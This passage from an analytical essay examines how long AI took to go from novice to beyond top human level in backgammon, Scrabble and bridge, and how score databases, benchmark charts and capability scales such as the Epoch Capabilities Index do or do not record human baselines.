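|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 (work on BKG begins) | 5 years | 20 years | 24 years |
| 1979 (BKG beats intermediates) | Under 1 year | 15 years | 19 years |

If the win over Villa marks the point when AI passed the top of the human range, backgammon had one of the shortest crossings of any game. The developers' own analysis of that match suggests the crossing took 15 to 24 years.

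### Scrabble: an expert in its first tournament

Scrabble players make crossing words from seven lettered tiles drawn at random, with a 50-point bonus, called a bingo, for using all seven at once. Stuart Shapiro and Howard Smith published the first documented Scrabble program in 1977. Its strength against people is unknown. The game suits computers unusually well because much of the difference in skill between people is vocabulary, and a program can store the whole official list of more than 100,000 words and find every legal play. A program that did this and always made the highest-scoring play would probably beat any human beginner, so early programs may have started above the bottom of the human range.

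Brian Sheppard began working on a Scrabble program in 1983 and on its successor, Maven, in 1986. In December 1986 Maven entered a tournament with an elite field, won eight of its ten games and came second on a tie-break. A program exactly as good as its opponents would win at least eight of ten games about 5% of the time. Maven was therefore probably at least as strong as that field in the year Sheppard started it, though ten games are too few to tell whether it was stronger than the very best players.

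Maven's later design helps explain how it got there so quickly. A position offers more than 700 legal plays on average, and over 5,000 if the player holds both blank tiles. Maven uses several routines to cut these to a shortlist of 20 to 30. One looks for plays that score well and leave useful letters in hand, which make a bingo more likely next time. Another looks for plays that make a bingo harder for the opponent. Maven then simulates the next few turns about 1,000 times for the shortlisted plays, with random tiles for the unseen letters, and picks the play with the best average result.

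Sheppard thought most of this was unnecessary, because a program that always chose the top move from the routine that rates moves by score and leftover letters would already play at championship level. That routine is simple enough for one person to write in a few years, and it relies on knowing the words, which is the part of the game people find hardest.

Sheppard didn't get a proper test against top players until the late 1990s, after he had added the simulations and better endgame play:

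- In 1997 Maven lost both games of a short match against Adam Logan, one of the best players in North America.
- In March 1998 it beat the world champion, Joel Sherman, and the runner-up, Matt Graham, by six games to three. The two men played as a team, which may have helped or hindered them.
- In July 1998 it beat Logan by nine games to five.

Maven won 15 of its 23 games in 1998. An equal player would do at least that well about one time in ten, so the scores favour Maven but don't prove it was stronger. The errors are more convincing evidence. Analysis of the second Logan match found that Maven lost about nine points a game through errors and Logan lost about 40. Programming faults, which Sheppard then corrected, caused more than a third of Maven's lost points. This measure removes most of the luck of the tiles because it compares each play with the best one available on the same board,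 but it depends on a person or program correctly identifying the best play.

Sheppard (2002), in *World-championship-caliber Scrabble*, claims that programs had surpassed the strongest human players and that Maven was the first to demonstrate it. He had earlier challenged anyone who disagreed to come and play, and reported that nobody had accepted.

The best-known later match was in Toronto in 2006, when Quackle, an open-source program, lost its first two games against the former world champion David Boys and then won the next three. The result is weak evidence that Quackle was the better player, because two equal players would each have a 50% chance of winning a five-game match. Maven's results from eight years earlier are much stronger evidence that computers had overtaken people at Scrabble, although press coverage made the 2006 match look like the moment it happened.

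The crossing time depends mainly on how much credit to give the Maven of 1986:

| Entry date | Exit in 1986 (Maven's first tournament) | Exit in 1998 (Maven's matches) |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 (first documented program) | 9 years | 21 years |
| 1986 (Maven) | Under 1 year | 12 years |

The 1986 result suggests the true figure is nearer the short end. Maven was already competing with elite players then, and Sheppard spent part of the next 12 years waiting for a match that would prove its strength.

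### Bridge: good with the cards, weak in the auction

Four people play bridge in two partnerships, with 13 cards each. They first hold an auction, in which players propose how many tricks their side will take and use their bids to give their partners information about their hands. One player on the side that wins the auction, the declarer, then plays both their own hand and their partner's hand, which lies face up on the table, while the two opponents defend.

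Programmers had started working on bridge by the early 1960s, but the commercial programs of the 1980s were poor. Bob Hamman, who won the world team championship seven times, said in 1994 that programs "would have to improve to be hopeless". Ginsberg introduced his own program in 1998, and in *GIB* (2011) he rated the strongest of its rivals slightly below average club players. Average club players are much better than beginners, so AI had entered the human range in bridge by about 1997, and possibly decades earlier.

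Tournament organisers reduce the luck of the deal by having two pairs play the same cards at different tables and comparing the results. They convert the difference into International Match Points (IMPs), which keep one freak deal from deciding a match. A good deal of luck remains. Ginsberg gives a standard deviation of about 5.5 IMPs for a single deal. Experts beat average club players by about 1.5 IMPs a deal, and the world's best are about 0.5 better still. The formula above then gives these numbers of deals:

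| Difference to detect | IMPs per deal | Deals needed |
|---|---|---|
| Expert against average club player | 1.5 | About 50 |
| World's best against expert | 0.5 | About 465 |
| Gain from a 1990s improvement to the program Bridge Baron | 0.33 | About 1,050 |

Most bridge programs before 1998 tried to imitate people by recognising a familiar type of deal and applying the standard technique for it. Matthew Ginsberg's GIB instead dealt out the unseen cards at random about 50 times, in ways that fitted the bidding and play so far. It worked out the best play for each deal as if all four hands were face up, then chose the card with the best average result. Other competitive programs soon switched to searching too.

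This method puts too little value on a careful plan that works for several different layouts. The declarer can see every card in each imagined deal, so the program in effect assumes that it will know where the missing cards are by the time it has to choose. Ginsberg's later work dealt with this by recording the set of layouts in which a plan succeeds, instead of an average number of tricks.

The first of GIB's two notable results against experts in 1998 came at the World Bridge Championships, in a contest of set card-play problems. GIB came twelfth of 35 in a field of leading players, scoring 11,210 points out of 24,000 against 16,850 for the winner, Michael Rosenberg. Ginsberg attributed about 6,000 of the lost points to GIB's failure to draw the right conclusions from the bidding, and about 6,000 more to hands that needed a plan combining several chances. Everyone faced the same problems,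 so luck played a small part, and a mid-table place among experts is good evidence of expert card play.

GIB also played 14 deals against Rosenberg and Zia Mahmood, both world-class players, and lost by only 6.31 IMPs. The standard deviation over 14 deals is about 21 IMPs. By Ginsberg's figures, a pair of average club players should lose such a match by about 28 IMPs but would do as well as GIB roughly one time in seven, so the result was no more than promising. Still, GIB's progress persuaded Mahmood to withdraw the £1 million he had offered in 1990 to anyone whose program could beat him.

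Ginsberg reported that strong players who used GIB thought its overall play was comparable to a human expert's, with bidding its weakest part. GIB chose bids using a database of several thousand rules, and any gap or error in those rules could lead it to bid badly. For instance, if a rule had the opponents respond foolishly to some bid, GIB would favour that bid because it expected the foolish response.

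### What did NooK win in 2022?

In March 2022 the French company NukkAI staged a contest in Paris between its bridge program NooK and eight world champions. The champions played 800 deals in total, in 80 sets of ten. NooK played the same cards in the same role and had the higher score in 67 sets. Two equal players would split the sets about evenly, with a standard deviation of 4.5 sets. NooK's result is six standard deviations above an even split, so luck almost certainly doesn't explain it. The early backgammon and Scrabble matches all had much smaller samples.

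The contest left out the auction, however, and NooK and the champions played only as declarer, against bridge programs much weaker than expert humans. In an ordinary game, a player bids on every deal but is declarer on only about one in four, and otherwise defends or lays down a hand for partner to play. Bidding and defence depend on communication between partners, who use bids and discards to show what they hold. NooK was therefore better than the champions at one important part of bridge, against opponents whose habits the champions may have found hard to read.

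No program appears to have beaten a leading human team at the whole game of bridge in a long match, so AI has not finished crossing the human range in bridge as of 2026. In the World Computer-Bridge Championship, programs play only each other. Since 2019 several groups have trained neural networks to bid in the auction and have reported better results than WBridge5, a French program that has won the championship several times. These tests compared one program with another and usually scored each contract by assuming perfect play with all the cards visible, so they don't measure how the networks would do against champions.

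Bridge partners must explain to their opponents what their bids mean, a difficulty that chess and Go programmers never faced. Two copies of a network that train together can develop a private bidding code that works well but that nobody can explain. A human tournament would not allow such a code, and a match would be fair only if the human players could understand it.

Nobody knows whether the best current systems could already beat a top bridge team. This may be partly because no such match has been played, as in Othello before 1997. The record supports only a censored duration, with at least 29 years having passed by 2026 since programs entered the human range.

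| Game | Entry | Exit | Crossing time | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | 1974–1979 | 1994–1998 | 15–24 years | Yes |
| Scrabble | 1977–1986 | 1986–1998 | At most 21 years | Yes |
| Bridge (whole game) | Early 1960s–1997 | Not yet shown | At least 29 years so far | No; champions beaten only at declarer play, in 2022 |

NooK only had to play the cards, whereas the bridge programs of 1997 also had to bid and defend. Its win therefore doesn't give the missing date when AI passed the best human bridge players, and the 25 years from 1997 to that win should not be counted as the crossing time. The same mistake is possible in poker, where Cepheus solved only the two-player game with fixed bets.

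Winning at one part of a task also doesn't show how well a program does the rest. Suppose a program gains half an IMP a deal over the best players through its card play but loses one IMP a deal through its bidding. It would win a contest without an auction, but at real bridge it would be half an IMP a deal behind, which is the gap Ginsberg gave between an ordinary expert and the best players in the world. A compilation could list declarer play separately, but it would need the date when a program first played a hand as well as a human beginner, and nobody seems to have recorded that.

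## What do public databases of AI scores and human baselines record?

Several groups collect AI scores as developers publish them, but most of these collections include only one human score per task. That is enough to date AI's exit from the human range, but not its entry, so entry dates can be missing even for recent tasks, like the one for declarer play in bridge.

### The Swedish chess list

The Swedish Chess Computer Association's rating list, which supplied the 2006 exit date for chess, covers only that game but has the longest run of data. *Measuring the Progress of AI Research*, by Eckersley and Nasser, records the list's top program for almost every year from 1984 to 2016. The top rating rose from 1631 in 1984 to 2902 in 2006 and 3366 in 2016. The association was still publishing the list in July 2020.

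The list starts too late to show when programs entered the human range. Its first rating, 1631, is about 830 points above the 800 that AI Impacts took for a beginner, so programs had already crossed much of the range by then. Based on the list alone, the crossing took at least 22 years, from 1984 to 2006.

The Swedish list also covers only programs that members could run on their own computers, so it lags behind the best systems. In American tournaments, programs reached 2000 points in 1978 and 2200 in 1981. Those levels correspond to about 1850 and 2050 on the Swedish scale, which the list's leaders passed nine years later, in 1987 and 1990. The list still lagged at the end of 1997, when its best program had 2418 points and Eckersley and Nasser put Deep Blue at 2725.

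### The Electronic Frontier Foundation's notebook

In 2017 Eckersley and Nasser of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American organisation that campaigns for civil liberties online, built a public notebook of AI results called the AI Progress Measurement project. They took data from blog posts, specialist websites and review articles, and EFF says they searched the research literature where those sources lacked data. Their sources included the Swedish list and Grace's 2013 report.

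The notebook has 1,702 measurements on 134 metrics, each a way of scoring a task, usually on a particular test. Eckersley and Nasser marked 62 metrics as solved, and 46 of those are for video games. They gave no metric for 34 of their 58 problems. They called human performance "a very arbitrary standard" and labelled problems by whether capable people in general could do them or only the very best people and organisations.

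Some of the notebook's series need care. Its chess table mixes the Swedish ratings with those of another rating list and, for Deep Blue, a figure from the question-and-answer site Quora. The program Rybka's rating falls in the table from 2995 in May 2006 to 2902 that December, but the two ratings come from different lists and different versions of the program, so the fall doesn't show that Rybka got weaker.

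EFF stopped updating the notebook after 2017. It keeps the page for historical interest under the title *Measuring the Progress of AI Research (Archived)*.

### Papers with Code

Papers with Code was a much larger collection, which volunteers could edit. According to Codesota's *Papers with Code, retired* (2026), the site opened in 2018, Meta bought it in 2019, and it listed 9,327 benchmarks at its peak. Each leaderboard combined a task, a dataset and a metric, and ranked programs by score. This format did not include human scores, so anyone who wants to measure how long AI took to cross the human range has to find them elsewhere.

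Many benchmarks also have too few results to trace progress. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) examined 1,318 language benchmarks with at least one reported result and found results from three or more dates for only 661 of them (50%). The share was 51% for language and image benchmarks together.

Meta closed the site in July 2025, but its data remain public, according to Coursera. The *paperswithcode Archive* of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, holds the evaluation tables. In June 2026 Niels, an engineer at the company, wrote that he was reviving the service. AI agents read the papers and fill in the leaderboards, and he checks the results.

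### The AI Index and Epoch's hub

Stanford University's AI Index is a series of reports, rather than a database, that gathers statistics on AI research, investment and performance. It began with Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017). EFF supplied some of the data for that edition, according to ScienceBlog's *Artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field*, so agreement between EFF and the AI Index isn't independent confirmation.

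AI Index (2019) puts the first method to surpass human performance on ImageNet in 2015. This agrees with AI Impacts' date for AI leaving the human range, but the date AI entered that range depends on a second human level. The 2025 edition compares AI with human baselines on eight benchmarks, including reading comprehension, competition mathematics and doctoral-level science questions. Voronoi's *Comparing AI vs. Human Performance in Technical Tasks* reproduces this comparison, which shows AI still behind people only on a test of questions that combine text and images. A single line marks human performance on all eight benchmarks, although different kinds of people almost certainly set the baselines for doctoral-level science and ordinary reading.

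Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, keeps a Benchmarking Hub of scores for recent models. Others still used Epoch's data in 2026, including Our World in Data in *Highest MMLU score achieved by an AI model, by country of origin*. Epoch also combines many benchmarks into one capability score, but General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* points out that this score is not anchored to human performance.

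Adding people to such data is difficult because few have taken the tests. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* describes a table of scores for AI models and groups of people on benchmarks. Only 6% of its cells are filled, and unskilled people had mostly taken tests that people find easy. Hard benchmarks therefore usually lack a score for the low end of the human range, which is needed to tell when AI entered that range.

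### The chart that TIME reprinted

The best-known chart of AI overtaking people comes from *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), which proposed a platform where people write test questions that fool current models, so that the test gets harder as the models improve. To explain why the field needed such a platform, Kiela and colleagues plotted AI scores on several popular benchmarks against human performance. They wrote that AI used to take decades to surpass estimates of human performance on a benchmark, but routinely took only a few years on newer ones.

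Two years later, four researchers including Douwe Kiela and Tristan Thrush extended the chart with newer tests of language models. They explained the method in Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI*. For each benchmark they took the best score in the paper that introduced it as the starting score $S$, and a human score $H$. They then rescaled every later score $X$:

$$z = \frac{X - H}{|S - H|}$$

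The starting score becomes −1 and the human score becomes 0. TIME's *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down* reprinted the chart with the starting score at 0 and the human score at 100, which is the same picture with different labels:

$$P = 100 \times \frac{X - S}{H - S} = 100\,(1 + z)$$

The formula for $P$ works for both error rates and percentages correct, because both of its differences change sign. The formula for $z$ gives the wrong sign for error rates, so the researchers must have converted errors into scores where higher is better.

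MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general and professional knowledge, makes a simple example. Understanding AI reports that the language model GPT-3 had the best score, 43.9%, when the test came out in 2020, and that GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023. If the human score is 89%, then

$$P = 100 \times \frac{86.4 - 43.9}{89 - 43.9} \approx 94$$

GPT-4 had covered 94% of the distance from GPT-3's score to the human score. This is not 94% of the human range, because the formula doesn't include a human beginner's score.

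### Where does a beginner sit on the chart?

ImageNet is the only benchmark on the chart for which we have both machine scores and several human levels. In the table below, the starting score is the error of the best program of 2010, and the human score is the trained annotator's 5.1% error. The machine errors come from Eckersley and Nasser, and the volunteers are the five people Korzekwa tested for AI Impacts.

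| Program or person | Top-5 error (%) | Position on the 0–100 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Program of 2010 | 28.2 | 0 |
| Weakest volunteer | 26 | 9 |
| Program of 2011 | 25.8 | 10 |
| Median volunteer | 19 | 40 |
| AlexNet, 2012 | 16.4 | 51 |
| Program of 2013 | 11.7 | 71 |
| Best volunteer | 11 | 74 |
| Program of 2014 | 7.4 | 90 |
| Trained annotator | 5.1 | 100 |
| Program of December 2015 | 3.6 | 107 |

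(AI Impacts used an error of 15.3% for AlexNet, which would move it to 56 and leave the dates as they are.)

The curve takes five years to climb from 0 to 100. AI took the first two years to match the median volunteer, who was untrained, and the next three to match the annotator.

On another benchmark the error could be in the opposite direction. If the first program did worse than a human beginner, the curve includes time before AI entered the human range and overstates the crossing time. If the program did better than a beginner, AI had already entered the range when the benchmark appeared, and the curve understates the crossing time. Nobody can tell which applies without measuring a beginner's score, and the chart's makers had no reason to measure it.

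The zero also depends on when the test was published. GPT-2, an older model, scores 32.4% on MMLU, little better than the 25% expected from guessing. If GPT-2 had still been the best model when the test appeared, GPT-3 would have been at 20 on the chart instead of 0, and the curve would have started earlier, but the exit date would have been the same.

### Our World in Data's copy

Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* (2024) republishes the Contextual AI data on a scale from −100 to 0. It covers 12 benchmarks from 1998 to 2023 and names each after an ability, so a set of handwritten digits becomes "Handwriting recognition" and a collection of difficult language-model tasks becomes "Complex reasoning". Readers can easily mistake the date when AI passed people on one test for the date when it passed them at the whole ability.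 Kiela and colleagues themselves warned that models surpass people only "according to the narrow criteria used to define human performance".

The file behind the chart has three fields: the ability, the year and the rescaled score. Nobody can recover the original scores from it, because a rescaled score of about −6 could mean an AI score of 86.4% with a human score of 89% and a starting score of 43.9%, or an AI score of 94.6% with a human score of 97% and a starting score of 57%. Neither the file nor the Contextual AI article gives a source for the human scores. In August 2026, Our World in Data's *Test scores of the AI relative to human performance* (2024) still listed 2023 as the last year of data. The next update is due in December 2026.

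These charts all draw on Papers with Code, so an error in its leaderboards could appear in all of them. Contextual AI found its results mainly through Papers with Code, and Our World in Data copied those results. The separate Our World in Data chart in *ImageNet* (Giattino, Mathieu and colleagues, 2023) is adapted directly from Papers with Code.

### What can we read out of each database?

| Database | Coverage | Human figure | State in 2026 | What it gives |
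|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish chess list | Chess programs on members' computers, from 1984 | None; set its level through games against Swedish players | Published at least until July 2020 | Exit in 2006; crossing of at least 22 years |
| EFF notebook | Games, images, language, speech | At most one target per metric | Frozen since 2017 | Exit dates up to 2017 |
| Papers with Code | Thousands of machine-learning benchmarks | No standard field | Closed in 2025; data archived, revival under way | Neither date without outside human scores |
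| Contextual AI chart | 12 benchmarks, 1998–2023 | One per benchmark, without a source | Article of 2023 | Exit dates only |
| Our World in Data | The same 12 benchmarks | The same figures, shown as zero | Data end in 2023; update due in December | Exit years only |
| AI Index | Eight benchmarks in the 2025 edition | One per benchmark | A report series, not a live database | Exit dates only |
| Epoch's hub | Scores of recent models | Rare, especially for unskilled people | In use | Neither date without outside human scores |

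No row records a complete crossing of the human range, and even the date AI left the range can depend on which results a compiler accepts. Eckersley and Nasser's ImageNet table includes an error rate of 4.58% from April 2015, with the algorithm's name replaced by "withdrawn". Someone looking for the first error rate below the human baseline of 5.1% would pick that entry. Without it, the first is from December 2015, eight months later.

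### When the human figures disagree

Speech recognition has the best-documented dispute over a human score. The usual test is Switchboard, a set of recorded telephone conversations, scored by the share of words transcribed wrongly. Microsoft announced in October 2016 that its system had matched people. Researchers at IBM and the crowdsourcing company Appen then measured human accuracy again and found it higher than Microsoft had claimed. An article republished by Strategic Study India (2017) reports that Microsoft had to cut its error rate by a further 12% before claiming parity again in 2017.

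A database that uses Microsoft's first human figure for Switchboard dates AI's exit from the human range to October 2016, and one that uses the later figure dates it to 2017. The difference is less than a year, which would hardly matter for chess but would be a large error for a benchmark that AI crossed in two or three years. Our World in Data's file has a single value per year for Switchboard, so readers can't tell which human figure was used.

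The human score for MMLU is even less secure. *AI vs. Human*, an online chart, gives it as around 89% without explaining who took the test. If that figure is right, GPT-4 had not yet matched people, but it would have passed them if the true figure were 86%. Whether AI had left the human range by 2023 therefore depends on a difference of three percentage points.

Estimates of human performance vary even more in some tasks. Eckersley and Nasser's notebook discusses how well people predict the next letter of a text, measured in bits per character, where fewer is better. Claude Shannon estimated human performance at 0.6 to 1.3 bits in 1951, and later studies found about 1.3, or much more for some texts. The notebook marks a related text-compression task as solved. A compiler who used 0.6 as the human level would set AI a target less than half that of a compiler who used 1.3.

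### What would a usable database contain?

Measuring how long AI took to cross the human range requires fields that these databases omit or fill only occasionally. The last column shows what is available for ImageNet, the best-documented benchmark.

| Field | Why it matters | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| At least two human levels, with a description of the people | One level gives only one end of the crossing | Five untrained volunteers; one trained annotator |
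| Number of people and the spread of their scores | Shows how far the dates could move by chance | Volunteers' errors from 11% to 26%; no spread for the top level |
| Test conditions | Time limits, aids and starting positions change scores | No time limit for the volunteers, under differing conditions |
| Original scores with exact dates | Lets others apply a different human level later | Yearly results, 2010–2017 |
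| First attempts, including weak ones | Without them AI may have entered the range before the data begin | An error of 28.2% in 2010, worse than every volunteer |

Scores on the Atari video games in the notebook can depend heavily on how the game starts. Researchers started some games after a random number of idle moves and others from positions that expert players had reached. In *Alien*, one learning program scored 4,461 with idle starts and 1,487 with expert positions. A human score from one condition therefore can't be compared with a machine score from the other.

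The first AI attempt is the hardest field to fill, because researchers usually design a benchmark around what current programs can nearly do. Games are easier because their rules existed long before the programs did. For a benchmark, people compiling the data can only run older programs on the new test, as happened with GPT-2 and MMLU.

The lower human level is easier to recover because researchers can give a fixed test to untrained people today and then look up the first program that beat them. Korzekwa did this for ImageNet in 2020 and dated AI's entry into the human range to 2012. The method works only if the questions and the original machine scores survive. The archived tables from Papers with Code could support it for other benchmarks, but the rescaled figures in Our World in Data's file could not.

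## Can one scale for AI and humans date several crossings at once?

To directly date AI's entry into the human range on hundreds of old benchmarks, we would have to give each one to untrained people, as Korzekwa did with ImageNet. A common scale could avoid this. If we knew how hard each benchmark was relative to the others, we could place a group of people on the scale using the two or three tests they did take, predict their scores on the rest, and look up when AI models passed those scores.

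### A scale for models and benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built a scale of this kind for AI models. Most benchmarks reach saturation, the point at which the best models score too high for the test to separate them, within months or a few years, so no single benchmark can track progress for long. The researchers gave each model $m$ a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. One equation links these numbers to the model's score:

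$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The Elo formula has the same shape, with an opponent's rating in place of the benchmark's difficulty. Elo uses the same steepness for every chess game, set by the number 400, but here each benchmark has its own.

The fitting goes as follows:

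1. Collect the scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, after dropping models that had taken three benchmarks or fewer. About four-fifths of the possible pairs of model and benchmark had no score.
2. Set every capability and difficulty to 0 and every slope to 1, and use the equation to predict each score.
3. Change all the numbers together until the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores are as small as possible, with a small penalty for extreme values.
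4. Fix the zero and the unit. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does stretching the scale while flattening the slopes. The researchers therefore gave one common-sense language test, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

This procedure can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' results link the tests, much as a chain of games links two chess players who have never played each other.

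GPT-4 scored 1.60 on the scale and GPT-5 scored 2.65. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 0.67. Ho and colleagues fitted the scale without using release dates, so the steady rise isn't built in. They also refitted it 100 times on random subsets of the benchmarks and got a median of 0.54 units a year, so the trend doesn't depend on a few particular tests.

They acknowledged two weaknesses that matter more once people are added to the scale. A single number can't show that a model is strong in one area and weak in another. Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on GeoBench, which tests the ability to identify where a picture was taken. The estimated difficulty of the newest benchmarks is also probably too high, because most models score near zero on them, and such scores give little information about how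 far out of reach a test is.

Epoch AI's combined capability score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), is a regularly updated version of this scale. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. As with Elo ratings, only the differences between values are meaningful, and Epoch AI notes that values can shift slightly whenever it refits the index. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a switch to a method that gives a range of plausible values for each model but keeps the equation above.

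Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4 points. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model has to gain about 35 points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. A steep benchmark therefore measures a test-taker's position precisely, but only near its own difficulty.

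### Entering people as if they were models

In 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab collected published human scores, sorted them by level of expertise, and added each group of people to this scale as if it were another model. It dated the crossings using a straight line through the capabilities of the three best models at each time.

| Group | Capability | Date AI passed it | Scores behind the position |
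|---|---|---|---|
| Average human (crowd workers, non-specialists) | 0.55 | December 2022 | MMLU 34.5%; ScienceQA 88.4% |
| Skilled generalist (educated, but in another field) | 1.54 | February 2024 | GPQA Diamond 21.9%; GSM8K 96.8%; MATH Level 5 40%; OSWorld 72.4% |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | May 2025 | GPQA Diamond 81.2% and 69.7%; MMLU 89.8% |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | None given; nearly reached in early 2026 | FrontierMath 35%; PRBench Finance 79.6% |
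| Top performer | 4.53 | October 2027 (projected) | MATH Level 5 90%; GeoBench 90% |

(GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, ScienceQA of school science and GSM8K of school arithmetic problems. MATH Level 5 and FrontierMath are competition and research-level mathematics. OSWorld tests the use of a computer, and PRBench Finance professional work in finance. The lab also lists a TriviaQA score of 79.7% for average humans, but it removed that test from the main analysis.)

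AI took 29 months to go from the level of the average human to that of the domain expert, and it is projected to reach the top performer's level after 58 months in total. Both times are short compared with the three decades or more for chess. The starting level is an ordinary person rather than a beginner in each subject, and the projected date for reaching the top performer has a 95% range of May 2027 to March 2028.

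The dates aren't those of particular models. They are points on the fitted line, so each crossing time is just a distance divided by a speed:

$$\text{crossing time} = \frac{C_{\text{upper}} - C_{\text{lower}}}{\text{gain per year}}$$

The lab's dates imply a gain of about 0.82 units a year. The domain expert is 1.99 units above the average human, and the top performer is 1.99 units above the expert, so each gap takes 2.4 years to cross at that rate. Any error in a group's position shifts its date proportionally, by about seven months for half a unit.

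### How firm are the positions?

Most of the groups have only two to four scores. The top performer's position comes from the best GeoBench player and a student with three gold medals from the International Mathematical Olympiad, who scored 90% on MATH Level 5. Scores this high give an imprecise position because the curve flattens near the top. If the student had got half of the missed questions right, the score would have been 95%, and by the equation that takes the same gain in capability as going from 50% to 68%. The lab's range for October 2027 leaves out uncertainty about the top performer's position, so the true range must be wider.

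The expert position has a different problem, which is that its MMLU score of 89.8% is an estimate by the test's creators and nobody took the test to produce it. That estimate is probably also the source of the unexplained human score of about 89% in online charts. When the lab revised its data later in 2026, it described the figure as based on the 95th percentile of student results and moved it to a new group of top high-school students. It also moved the Olympiad medallist from top performer to domain expert. These two changes affect a third of the domain expert's evidence and half of the top performer's.

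Two groups of experts also got quite different results on GPQA Diamond. One group, people who had or were working towards doctorates in the relevant subjects, scored 81.2%, and PhD-level experts recruited by OpenAI scored 69.7%. Turning the equation round converts that gap into capability:

$$\Delta C = \frac{1}{\alpha_b}\left(\ln\frac{0.812}{0.188} - \ln\frac{0.697}{0.303}\right) \approx \frac{0.63}{\alpha_b}$$

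The gap would equal 3 ECI points if GPQA Diamond were as steep as ARC-AGI, and about 8 if it were as shallow as WeirdML. The best models have recently gained about 15 points a year, so our choice of experts would move a date based on this test alone by two to six months. That error is tolerable for a crossing of 29 months but large for some of the shorter intervals between groups.

The two scores for average humans imply very different dates. Crowd workers got 34.5% on MMLU, a score GPT-3 had already beaten in 2020, so on that test AI entered the human range at least two years before the lab's date of December 2022. That date is a compromise between the MMLU result and the crowd workers' 88.4% on ScienceQA, and doesn't mark a crossing on either test.

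Guessing also makes it hard to place skilled generalists on the scale. They scored 21.9% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from chance, which shows only that they knew too little to answer the questions. People who knew far less could have got the same score. But the equation runs from 0 to 100%, so it converts 21.9% into a definite position.

### The benchmarks the lab left out

The lab removed 8 of the 38 benchmarks before fitting, including ARC-AGI and WinoGrande. Most of the 8 are tests that people find easy and AI models have found hard. With all 38 included, average humans ranked above both skilled generalists and domain experts.

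That absurd result arises because the scale measures difficulty by how badly AI models do, so puzzles that defeated models count as very hard, and anyone who solves them counts as very capable. Crowd workers had mostly taken such puzzles and scored 77% on ARC-AGI. Skilled generalists had mostly taken difficult science and mathematics tests and scored lower. If the same people had taken all the tests, the experts would presumably have done at least as well as the crowd workers on the easy puzzles.

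The lab checked this by filling in some of the missing scores, assuming that generalists and experts would score 100% wherever average humans had scored above 90%. Most of the expert groups then moved back above the average human, although the average human still came out higher than seems right. So missing data explain much of the anomaly. The lab thinks they probably explain the rest too, since no average humans had taken the hard tests.

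I doubt that more data would fully fix the problems with a single scale, though. People's skills come in a fairly predictable order, so someone who can solve a doctoral chemistry problem can also answer a question about everyday physical events. AI models often solve the chemistry problem but fail the everyday question, so no single ordering of tests by difficulty can be right for both people and AI, however many people take the tests.

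Leaving out the eight benchmarks gives a sensible ordering of people, but it also removes the abilities on which models lagged behind ordinary people. The December 2022 date therefore applies to technical and scientific questions with definite answers, which is how the lab describes it. A reader objected that AI can't have passed the average human or the expert, since both are still employable. The lab replied that experts had taken these tests and scored lower than the leading models, but agreed that this doesn't mean a model could do their jobs. Both of the lab's points seem right to me, and the labels "average human" and "domain expert" make it easy to confuse test scores with the ability to do a job.

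The human scores are another weakness. The lab cites a 2025 conference paper in which Wei and colleagues argued that existing human baselines are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support firm comparisons with AI, and it recommends their checklist for future studies. The lab's own table supports their criticism. One score comes from a single doctoral student in computer science, another from nine non-specialists and a third from three volunteers. The FrontierMath figure is the share of problems that at least one of several teams solved in four and a half hours with internet access. The PRBench Finance figure is the rate at which human experts agreed with each other, not a score on the test.

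*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, sets out what developers should publish with a human baseline, including the performance statistics, any important differences between the people's test and the AI's, and the incentives used to keep participants trying. Developers without a baseline should explain why and justify the comparison they use instead. Few of the lab's sources appear to give all of this information, and without it readers can't tell whether the expert scores of 81% and 70% on GPQA Diamond differ because the experts or the test conditions differed.

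### Four abilities, four sets of dates

In late August 2026 the same group published a version with four abilities instead of one. A test-taker $m$, whether a model or a group of people, has an ability $\theta_{mk}$ for each $k$ from 1 to 4, and each benchmark gives each ability a weight $a_{bk}$:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = g_b + (1-g_b)\,\sigma\!\left(\sum_{k=1}^{4} a_{bk}\,\theta_{mk} - d_b\right)$$

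Here $d_b$ is again a difficulty, and $g_b$ is the score that guessing would earn, which deals with the problem of the 21.9%. Strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. The researchers chose how many abilities to use and named each one only after seeing which benchmarks depended on it most. The dates below assume that the best models keep improving at their recent rate.

| Ability | Typical benchmarks | Best models in August 2026 | Projection |
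|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI and other abstract puzzles | Probably above average humans, level with skilled generalists | Domain experts by spring 2027, top performers by mid-2028 |
| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro | Just reaching skilled generalists | Committee of domain experts by mid-2027 |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, WMDP | Above every human group | None needed |
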